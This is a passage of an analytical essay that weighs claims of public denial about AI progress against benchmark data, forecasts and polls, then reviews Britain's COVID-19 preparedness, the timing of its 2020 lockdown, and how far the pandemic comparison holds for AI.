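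Clark went further and said that the growth rate was increasing. Epoch's public data show one clear acceleration, in 2024, and then a fairly straight line. METR did find a further acceleration in its study of Anthropic, but it had access to models that the company had not released. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos. That person would have been reasoning correctly from the available evidence, so it would be unfair to call them a denier because they lacked Anthropic's internal evidence.

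A sceptic can also reasonably point to weaknesses in the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes those models look more capable than they are. It also warns against generalising from its study of the 2024 acceleration, because progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### How long a task AI can finish

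METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long human experts take to do the same tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system is predicted to complete half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter because the system has to succeed more often.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists estimates of how long a programmer would need for the tasks each model could complete. The estimate was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, about three hours for GPT-5, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could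 finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The doubling time has also shortened. In January, METR (2026) calculated 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days, or a little over four months, since 2023. Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months. A task length that doubles every 196.5 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. If the faster trend continued, a task length of 40 hours today would reach 400 hours in one year and 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work, in two years.

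These figures are imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where it would fail. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe capabilities as getting harder to measure.

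METR also tested the models on tasks that call for judgement, and they did much worse. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by automatically rewarding correct answers, but they can't easily do that for choosing a research direction. So people who say that AI can do a week's programming and people who say that it still lacks judgement may both be right about the same model.

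METR has only about 30 staff, relies mainly on private philanthropy and receives free computing credits from the big AI companies. Yet The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that investors study METR's chart obsessively and AI companies compete for the highest score. Some people joke that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets. Investors' interest in it suggests that few of the people Clark considers in denial work in finance.

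### ARC-AGI-3 since March

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how quickly knowledge of AI goes out of date. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but frontier models scored under 1%.

Six months later, OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9%. In November, the updated GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified. The test's release and the near-perfect scores all came within nine months, and Clark spoke in the middle of that period.

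But the 100% came from a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves, and a good one can also help the model keep track of what it has learned. On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness and 97.7% on Anthropic's own, thezvi reports.

The standard score is better for judging how well a model copes with something new by itself, while the adapted score shows what a company can get out of the model when it tries. The choice between them makes little difference to the question of denial. Someone who read in March that AI could not play these games, and repeated it in November, would have been badly wrong on either score. But they would have been right eight months earlier, and being out of date is much more forgivable than the denial Clark describes.

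### What informed people expected

Being surprised by AI progress isn't a sign of denial if even specialists underestimated it. Dated predictions are the best test of whether they did. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model in June 2022 to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of difficult school competition problems, but it scored 50.3%.

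In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts similar questions. One was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. The table shows how likely participants thought this and three other results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
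| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These are poor forecasts, and they came from people who had thought about the subject for months and had an incentive to be accurate. The experts did better, so knowing about AI helped. But the four misses aren't independent, because anyone who failed to foresee, just before ChatGPT appeared, how much language models would improve was bound to get all of these questions wrong.

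AI researchers changed their minds quickly too. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later that date had moved up 13 years, to 2047, which suggests that AI was progressing faster than researchers had expected.

Even very well-informed people continue to be surprised by AI progress. Cosmos Institute records Clark saying that AI companies, including Anthropic, have "been continually surprised" by the size and speed of the jumps. According to thezvi, METR's own researchers had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic. Thezvi was surprised by their reaction but not by the acceleration itself.

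On benchmarks, though, the forecasters seem to have learned. On Manifold, people bet play money on *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* In April, traders gave a 28% chance to a score between 170 and 175, the most popular range, and a 45% chance to a higher one. Fable 5.2's score of 173.4 falls in the most popular range. When Clark told his audience in May that AI was likely to improve "a lot faster than people expect", that was no longer true for those who had been following the graph.

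### Mistakes in the other direction

People have also expected too much of AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Clark gave Cowen the similar example of self-driving cars, which had seemed to improve very fast but then took years of grinding work to become a real service.

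The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks today's forecasters are repeating the mistake. His evidence, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. The tasks that AI completes in real research there are much shorter than people predict from METR's chart, or from AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid progress. At a success rate of 80%, the task length inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than either predicted. Naam thinks this is because researchers build benchmarks from tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is messier.

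This is the best evidence that people who believe the graphs can fool themselves, but four months is a short time to measure a trend. The length of the tasks people give to AI also depends on their habits as well as on what AI can do. An employee who has always split jobs into two-hour pieces may keep doing so after the model can handle the whole job.

thezvi reaches the opposite conclusion about the same scenario. He reads METR's study as showing that the speed-up of AI research at Anthropic is several months ahead of AI 2027. Both writers can be right, because one measures the length of tasks and the other measures the pace at which models improve. AI is ahead of schedule on some measures and behind on others, so that comparison can't settle who is in denial.

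### What the public thinks

Polls suggest that much of the public takes AI seriously. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only one in ten were more excited than concerned. In a YouGov survey the same year, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation made the idea front-page news.

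This is hard to reconcile with the version of Clark's claim in which people deny the dangers. If anything, ordinary people worry more than specialists. When Pew put the same question to AI experts, only 15% were more concerned than excited. But a concerned answer is weak evidence of what someone believes about extinction, because a person who reads a list of possible disasters can say they are somewhat concerned about each without thinking any of them likely.

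Concern about AI is also a poor measure of how much people know about what it can do, because the experts knew far more than the public and worried less. Someone can dread AI because of a film and not know that it can program for a week. How much people use AI is a better guide. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it every day, up from 45% and 10% a year earlier.

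So almost half of employees hardly ever use AI at work, and many of the rest use it only occasionally. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email every few months wouldn't learn from that what an AI agent can do in eight days. Clark is probably right that many people don't know what the best systems can do, and daily users are the most likely to find out.

The polls are more consistent with people not acting on AI progress than with people being unaware of it. A person can believe that AI may be disastrous, and even that it will soon take their job, and still have nothing useful to do about it. Inaction by a government or a large employer is more serious, because they could do something. Clark told his Oxford audience that people at AI companies who try to imagine life after recursive self-improvement often ask whether anyone else is working on it, and that the answer is usually no.

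### The case that AI is a normal technology

The most developed disagreement with Clark comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who distrust estimates of extinction risk. In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" means that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that it will change the world over decades, at the pace that people and institutions change. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

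Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn the methods into products, and then people and organisations rearrange their work around the products. Benchmarks measure the first stage, and the third is much slower. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and trained their workers to suit them, which took about 40 years. Progress is slower still where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that hospitals adopted widely, but it turned out to miss two-thirds of cases.

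They also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most of them used it so little that it helped with only between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. A person could accept every number in Epoch's index, expect AI to keep improving, and still expect most of the economy to look familiar in ten years.

At Oxford, Clark responded to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument without naming them. "Tell me how the world stays normal", he said, given what AI was already doing. He said AI had given him in minutes what used to take weeks, and he compared Anthropic, with about 4,000 people, to a company of 40,000. He said work there changed so radically every three or four months that some people switched roles several times a year. His most conservative forecast was that large parts of the economy would change profoundly in the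 coming years.

This can happen more easily at Anthropic than almost anywhere else, because its main product is software, a computer can check much of the work, and nobody needs a licence to write code. Even there, progress has lagged far behind the productivity gains that employees report. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict roughly the same pattern for everyone else. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

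The wider economy still looks fairly normal, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor so far. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's survey for 2026 found that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. A technology can spread slowly at first and then quickly, as electricity did, so these numbers don't show that Clark will be wrong.

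Clark used to sound rather like Narayanan and Kapoor. In his 2025 conversation with Cowen, he predicted that the American economy would be growing by 3% to 5% a year in ten years, when other people in AI were talking about 20% or 30%. Cowen expected AI to add about half a percentage point to a baseline of 2.2%. Clark's forecast was lower than others in AI because large sectors such as health care adopt new things slowly, and because whenever AI researchers move from the digital world to the physical one, they meet "10,000 problems that they thought were paper cuts". But at Oxford he predicted a boom "the likes of which we have never seen".

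Clark had told Cowen that he would change his mind if AI began expanding what the physical economy can produce at a high and compounding rate, for instance by building and automating factories. That had not happened by May 2026 and hasn't happened since. Thezvi reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can make a robot unscrew a bottle cap, but that is much easier than building a factory. The main change by the time of the lecture was in Clark's experience of his own company. He may have been right to revise his forecast, but it is odd to accuse others of denial for holding a view close to the one he held 14 months earlier.

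The underlying disagreement is about whether people will limit how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect existing organisations to adopt it at their own pace, while Clark expects it to bypass them through new companies that are run by machines from the start and have no old habits to change. Such a company could take over online retailing without persuading existing shopkeepers to use AI, but it couldn't open a hospital without a regulator's permission. Clark's forecast that autonomous companies will earn tens of millions of dollars by November 2027 is therefore a useful test, though a weak one, since that is very little in a national economy.

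Slow adoption is also less reassuring about danger than about jobs. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it benefits from AI, but a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's computers only needs access to a capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, and that the best protection is to strengthen the targets of attacks. That is sensible, but the hospital has to act before the criminal does, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that hospitals are slow.

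## How preparation for COVID-19 failed

Clark blamed the damage from COVID-19 on poor planning and late action. Britain is a good test of both claims because it had rehearsed its pandemic plans and outsiders thought it one of the best-prepared countries in the world. A public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett, a former judge, has since questioned the ministers, officials and scientists who made the decisions.

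### Plans and rehearsals

British governments took pandemics seriously long before 2020. The 2017 National Risk Register, the public version of the government's list of possible emergencies, warned that an influenza pandemic could make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. It listed new infectious diseases separately, and estimated that an outbreak of one might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Officials had not imagined a catastrophe caused by an unfamiliar virus.

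The government's influenza strategy dated from 2011 and assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading. The plan was to slow it a little, treat the sick and wait for a vaccine. That is reasonable for influenza, because each infected person passes it on within about three days, often before anyone could trace their contacts. COVID-19 took about five or six days, which gave testing and tracing a better chance, but Britain had no system for large-scale testing or tracing.

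In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day scenario exercise, in which participants work through an imagined event in advance to find out what would break and who would have to act. It began in the seventh week of an imaginary flu pandemic. The official report concluded that Britain's preparations would not cope with a severe flu pandemic, and social care was among the weakest points. Ministers agreed to fix the gaps, but by June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations, according to BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. This was partly because officials had moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit.

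Britain had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. In February 2016 a smaller group met for Exercise Alice, a scenario in which travellers brought home MERS, a coronavirus that had caused an outbreak in South Korea the year before. The group suggested that officials study how South Korea had responded and consider what would work in Britain. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, later told the inquiry that Britain might have avoided the first lockdown if it had learned from other countries.

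In her first report, published in July 2024, Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", as the journalist Ben Ireland (2024) reported in *UK Government 'failed citizens' with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*. The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* adds that Hallett blamed scientists as well as ministers and civil servants. She thought better preparation might have reduced the deaths and the economic damage.

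### The best-prepared countries in the world

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first overall with 83.5 out of 100. Britain came second with 77.9, and first for speed of response. South Korea came ninth overall and New Zealand 35th. The index did not include Taiwan.

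Both leading countries then had some of the worst first waves in the rich world. The United States had also been warned. In 2019 its health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which a flu from China killed 586,000 Americans, and officials argued over who was in charge. When COVID-19 came, the test kits the government sent to laboratories in February were faulty, so for weeks hardly anyone could tell where the disease was. Reported American infections rose from a few dozen to 200,000 in March.

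The index had some value, since its compilers also warned that no country was fully prepared and that the average score was only 40. But it mostly measured things a country possesses, such as laboratories, laws and written plans, and could not measure whether a prime minister would use them in time. A high rank may even have done harm, because Hallett found that the widely held belief that Britain was well prepared made people slower to see the danger.

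### January to March 2020

Wuhan's health authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, and some British scientists were alarmed almost at once. Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, emailed senior colleagues about it on 3 January. In an account that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published as evidence, he describes the earlier outbreaks that had worried him. One was SARS, a related coronavirus, which killed 774 people in 2003 and cost about $40 billion. It stopped partly because infected people rarely passed it on before they had symptoms.

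The government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) held a precautionary meeting on 22 January, and the next day China sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. By the end of the month, Chinese doctors had published clinical data on patients, the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared an international emergency, and Britain had its first reported case.

Britain could have used February to expand testing, buy protective equipment and work out what a lockdown would involve. Hallett later called it a lost month. Officials already had a worst-case scenario in which 80% of the population caught the virus, which would mean more than 500,000 deaths if 1% of those infected died. Yet Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair the government's emergency committee until 2 March, when northern Italy's hospitals were already filling up.

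The government began a public information campaign on 4 March, and England recorded its first death the next day. On 12 March the government asked people with a new cough or a fever to stay at home, and it stopped testing in the community just as the virus was taking off. By then there had been 590 reported cases and 10 deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people were "really not able to conceptualise" how quickly exponential growth would turn such small numbers into very large ones.

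By 13 March it was clear that the true number of infections was several times higher than scientists had thought, and that the virus might overwhelm hospitals even if its spread was slowed, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. On 16 March the government advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact and asked whole households to isolate if one member was ill. It closed schools, pubs and restaurants on 20 March. Johnson announced a compulsory lockdown on the evening of 23 March, when there had been 6,650 reported cases and 335 deaths.

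Ten days passed between learning that the existing approach would fail and ordering the lockdown. But scientists did not spend all of March calling for a lockdown that ministers refused. The advisers understood exponential growth but underestimated its speed. In mid-March, SAGE's minutes put the doubling time at five to six days, about twice the real figure. Its data were old by the time they reached the modellers, and Britain was testing too few people to notice the faster spread.

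### The arithmetic of delay

If infections double every *d* days, then after *t* days there are 2^(t/d) times as many. If they double every three days, they grow by a factor of 2^(7/3), or about five, in a week and 2^(14/3), or about 25, in two weeks.

The answer depends heavily on *d*. *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* (Dropkin, 2020) estimated from deaths in England and Wales that the epidemic initially grew at a rate of 0.254 a day. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) by that rate gives a doubling time of about 2.7 days. The table compares this with the middle of SAGE's range.

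| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 days | 6 times | 35 times |
| 3 days | 5 times | 25 times |
| 5.5 days | 2.4 times | 6 times |

Someone who believed the last row would have thought a fortnight's delay cost about as much as one week really did.

Relying on deaths to judge the spread makes matters worse because deaths come late. If people die about three weeks after they catch the virus, and 1% of infected people die, then a single death suggests around 100 infections three weeks earlier. If infections double every three days, those 100 become 12,800 by the day of the death. One death is too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation shows that a government that waits for deaths before acting will already have a large epidemic.

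Delaying a lockdown also increases the number of deaths after it starts. If a lockdown makes infections fall by a fixed percentage each day, the number of people infected after it starts is proportional to the number infected on the day it starts, so locking down with five times as many infections means roughly five times as many later deaths. Extending the lockdown can't make up for this, because by then there are far fewer infections to prevent.

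### The 23,000 deaths

Hallett's second report, published in November 2025, described the response of Britain's four governments as "too little, too late". She found that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. According to modelling cited in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020.

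In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) simulated the epidemic separately in seven English regions, dividing people by age and stage of illness and treating care homes as a separate group. They adjusted the model until it matched records of deaths, hospital patients and test results, then ran it again with the lockdown moved. Locking down a week earlier reduced simulated first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), while locking down a week later increased them to 132,800. If the model is right, the earlier lockdown would have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

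This is a much smaller effect than the fivefold difference in the simple arithmetic, probably in part because of care homes. They accounted for about 28% of the deaths, and Knock and colleagues estimated that the virus kept spreading faster inside them after the lockdown had begun to work elsewhere. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used another model and found a bigger effect, with 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and 74% fewer confirmed cases. It also suggested that England could have left lockdown after 35 days instead of 69.

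In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation complained about how the inquiry had presented the 23,000. The executive summary said that modelling had "established" the reduction, which is too strong a word for any model. The regulator's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* explains that the inquiry calculated the 23,000 itself, from a 48% reduction in deaths given by Knock and colleagues and in evidence from one of them, Neil Ferguson. The inquiry also made a mistake about which measures the model had brought forward. Ferguson had since confirmed that they included the voluntary measures of 16 March as well as the compulsory lockdown, so the 23,000 is an estimate for introducing both a week earlier. Replying in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that the summary had been too definite, but said that the figure only illustrated a conclusion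 based on all of the evidence.

Wood and Wit (2021) make a more basic objection in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, where R is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. The original model let people's contacts change only in straight lines between chosen dates. In March those dates included the 16th and the 23rd but not the 20th, when schools and pubs closed, so the model could not easily show a sharp change then. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model with a flexible curve and corrected some of its assumed timings of the illness. In their version, R had probably fallen below 1 some days before the lockdown. They concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the original model to say how many people would have died if the lockdown had started on a different date.

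That is a serious criticism of the 23,000 figure, and a good reason not to quote it as if it were a count. It is a weaker criticism of the claim that Britain acted late. If the advice of 16 March and the closures of 20 March were enough to make infections fall, the same steps a week earlier would have done so when fewer people were infected, and Britain might not have needed a lockdown. Hallett also thinks earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary, but she thinks ministers had no acceptable alternative to it by 23 March. Wood and Wit would dispute that last point.

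Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, take 300,000 as the number of lives that all of Britain's restrictions might have saved, at ten years of life each, and £1 trillion as a conservative cost. That is about £333,000 for each year of life, whereas the health service usually pays no more than £30,000 for a drug that adds a year. They argue that poverty caused by the response may itself shorten lives. The calculation attributes the whole cost of the disruption to the restrictions, although frightened people would have stayed at home anyway, and the comparison assumes that hospitals would have stayed open under a cheaper policy. Still, the cost is a reason to distinguish acting early from acting drastically, since a government that acts earlier may have to do less.

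Knock and colleagues note that an early lockdown leaves more people who have never had the virus, so the next wave can be larger unless the government acts promptly again.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to expect growth to continue in a straight line. The pandemic let them test this on something their subjects cared about.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, questioned 459 Swiss students in late March 2020, when the country's universities and most of its shops were shut. One group read about an imaginary country with 974 infections, rising by 26% a day, and guessed the total after 30 days without a calculator. The right answer is about a million, but their median guess was 15,000. Another group was given the same problem but told that infections doubled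 every three days. Their median guess was 256,000, which was 17 times higher but still far too low.

The students were even worse at judging the benefit of precautions. Cutting the daily growth from 26% to 9% would prevent about 985,000 infections in the 30 days, but the median guess was 8,600. When students were instead given the growth as a doubling time and asked how long the precautions would delay the country's reaching a million infections, the median answer was 50 days, which was exactly right. Students who knew that other people underestimate exponential growth still underestimated it themselves.

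*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments run in the United States in the same month. In one, people guessed how many Americans had been infected on each of the previous five days. On average they underestimated the growth by 46%. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they had treated the growth as linear rather than ignored the disease. Conservatives did this more than liberals.

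Lammers and colleagues then tried to correct the mistake. In one experiment, half of the participants read a short warning that the number of patients was doubling every three days. In another, everyone learned the doubling time, but half had to work out the total 15 days ahead in three-day steps. The people who worked in steps gave final estimates 173% higher than the people who guessed in one go did. In both experiments, the people who received help supported social distancing more than the others did.

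The effect on opinions seems to be real but limited. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the stepwise experiment with 128 German politics students in November 2020. Politicians had been talking about exponential growth for months by then, yet the students who got no help still guessed far too low. Help raised the average estimate by 142%. It also made students more favourable to limits on meeting other people, but had no clear effect on their views of masks, closed restaurants or part-time schooling. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Jäckle and Ettensperger also suspected that 10% to 15% of the American participants had clicked at random, which would have inflated the American estimates.

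Students in the German experiment had to start from 50,000 American cases on 25 March and predict the total for 9 April. Five doublings give 1.6 million, but the United States had about 460,000 reported cases by then, because people had changed their behaviour and the growth had slowed. Exponential growth always ends, and a person who extends the curve without asking what might slow the growth can be as wrong as a person who draws a straight line.

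None of these experiments tested ministers, so they can't show that the bias caused the delay, though Whitty's evidence suggests that it contributed. SAGE's mistake about the doubling time had a different cause, and the remedy for it was more tests and faster data.

### Places that acted earlier

South Korea found its first case on 20 January 2020, ten days before Britain did. It had learned from MERS in 2015, when a single traveller started an outbreak that spread mostly through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The outbreak humiliated the government, which changed the law so that it could approve new tests in an emergency and trace contacts using phone and bank-card records. In December 2019, the country's disease control agency rehearsed its response to a mysterious pneumonia arriving from China.

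A week after South Korea's first case, officials called test manufacturers to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and promised quick approval. They approved the first test on 4 February. Later that month the virus spread through a large church in the city of Daegu, and South Korea could soon test more than 10,000 people a day. It closed schools and asked people to keep apart but never imposed a national lockdown. By the start of July it had recorded fewer than 300 deaths in a population of 52 million, slightly smaller than England's.

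After suffering badly from SARS in 2003, Taiwan built a permanent command centre for epidemics. On 31 December 2019, the day of Wuhan's announcement, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. Taiwan restricted travel, rationed masks so that everyone could get some, and enforced quarantine. It had seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

These countries had advantages that Britain lacked. Taiwan is an island and South Korea can in practice be reached only by sea and air, while travellers from Italy, Spain and France brought the virus to Britain more than a thousand separate times. People in both places were also used to masks. In January 2020, many British voters would have objected to the government reading their card payments.

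But experience of SARS or MERS wasn't essential. New Zealand had only a handful of SARS scares, and its pandemic plan, like Britain's, was written for influenza. In March 2020 its government decided that the plan did not fit and set out to eliminate the virus. It locked the country down on 25 March, two days after Britain but much earlier in its epidemic, with about 200 cases and no deaths. About 25 people died of COVID-19 there that year. New Zealand is remote and thinly populated, which helped, but its response shows that a government can abandon a plan that doesn't fit.

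### No plan, the wrong plan, or late action

The claim that the world was "unprepared" for COVID-19 could mean that governments had no plan, that they had planned for a different threat, or that they recognised the threat but acted too late. Each of these failures calls for a different remedy.

Britain did have plans, contrary to the charge that it had none, but they left out some important details. No British government had seriously considered what a national lockdown would do to schools, jobs or vulnerable people. When the lockdown began, the government had no strategy for ending it, and there was little planning for a second wave.

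There is strong evidence that Britain planned for the wrong threat. Its focus on influenza helps explain why it had so little testing and why officials were slow to consider stopping the virus rather than living with it. But planning for the wrong disease does not fully excuse the failure. A plan for SARS would have been wrong too, because it would have relied on isolating people with symptoms, and COVID-19 also spreads from people who have none. South Korea had prepared for MERS, which mostly spreads in hospitals, but its laws and laboratories still worked because they were useful against many diseases. In Britain, Oxford scientists who had been developing a MERS vaccine similarly adapted their method to make one for COVID-19 within a year.

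The evidence is strongest for late action, and the best of it comes from the autumn of 2020. By September, Britain already had tests, months of data and the experience of one lockdown. Scientists advised a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, but the government in London chose weaker restrictions. It imposed a second national lockdown on 5 November, which Hallett thinks an earlier circuit breaker might have shortened or avoided. The government acted late again in December, against the faster-spreading Alpha variant. In Scotland, by contrast, quick local restrictions that autumn slowed the growth in cases and avoided a nationwide lockdown.

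In the spring, the three failures were linked. Britain had few tests because it had planned for influenza, and the shortage led its scientists to underestimate how fast the epidemic was growing and ministers to wait. Better planning would probably have led to faster action in March, but the autumn showed that it would not have been enough by itself.

Late action looks more foolish in hindsight than it was. In 2009 Britain's chief medical officer warned that swine flu might kill 65,000 people in a worst case, and 457 died. Governments that had bought large stocks of vaccine then had to explain why. A minister in February 2020 could remember that episode, along with SARS and bird flu, which had also faded away. This history is a reason to take cheap precautions early, such as more tests and better data. It doesn't excuse the delays that autumn, when COVID-19 was already known to be dangerous.

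The governments eventually learned. When the Delta variant spread in 2021, they delayed lifting restrictions so that more people could get vaccinated first. Hallett still thinks they were lucky later that year, because the Omicron variant could have been disastrous if it had been as severe as earlier variants.

### What governments have changed

Hallett's 2024 report asked for a much simpler system of emergency planning, a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and an independent body with legal responsibility for preparedness (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). Her 2025 report made 19 more recommendations, mostly about who makes which decisions in an emergency and how to explain them to the public. Britain held a large exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025, nine years after Cygnus. Its value will depend on whether the government carries out more of its recommendations than the eight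 it carried out after Cygnus.

The United States has since cut back its preparations for pandemics. Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, but the Trump administration left it with almost no staff. In August 2025 the health department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest against COVID-19. The country left the WHO in January 2026.

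Most other countries have agreed on new rules. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing treaty on outbreaks, came into force in September 2025 and let the WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than it could raise in 2020. The WHO Pandemic Agreement goes further. The World Health Assembly, the meeting of WHO member states, adopted it on 20 May 2025 after three years of negotiation. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions.

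The agreement is not yet in force. Countries can sign it only after the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them, and negotiators were still working on that annex in 2026. Under the annex, countries would share samples quickly, and participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to about 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce in a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. After the agreement opens for signature, 60 countries must ratify it before it takes effect. It also states that the WHO can't order any country to lock down, close its borders or require vaccination, so national governments will still decide when to act, as they did in 2020.

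## Where the comparison between AI and COVID-19 holds and where it fails

Clark drew two lessons from the pandemic. In the lecture he warned against acting too late, and in the conversation that Cosmos Institute published he regretted that people had planned too little beforehand. To avoid acting late, people would have to decide in advance which measurement should trigger which response, and give somebody the power to act on it. Better planning would mean paying people to work out what would happen and what everyone would need.

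Foresight and prompt action don't always go together. New Zealand had a plan for the wrong disease and still locked down in time. Britain acted late again in autumn 2020, despite what it had learned by then. The small forecasting team Clark wanted the British government to set up might have improved the 2019 plans, but it wouldn't have made ministers act in September 2020, when scientists were already telling them to.

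### Earlier uses of the comparison

Others compared AI with pandemics before Clark did, and they drew different conclusions. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. Clark makes the same argument for planning ahead, and it doesn't depend on how fast AI grows.

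Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. A pandemic was still going on, and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They argued that if the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should shut down their data centres. They suspected that most signatories expected the danger to come only after some unforeseen scientific advance, in which case the harm AI was already doing should take priority. This is a reasonable way to rank problems, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks, because pandemics did not seem urgent in 2019 either.

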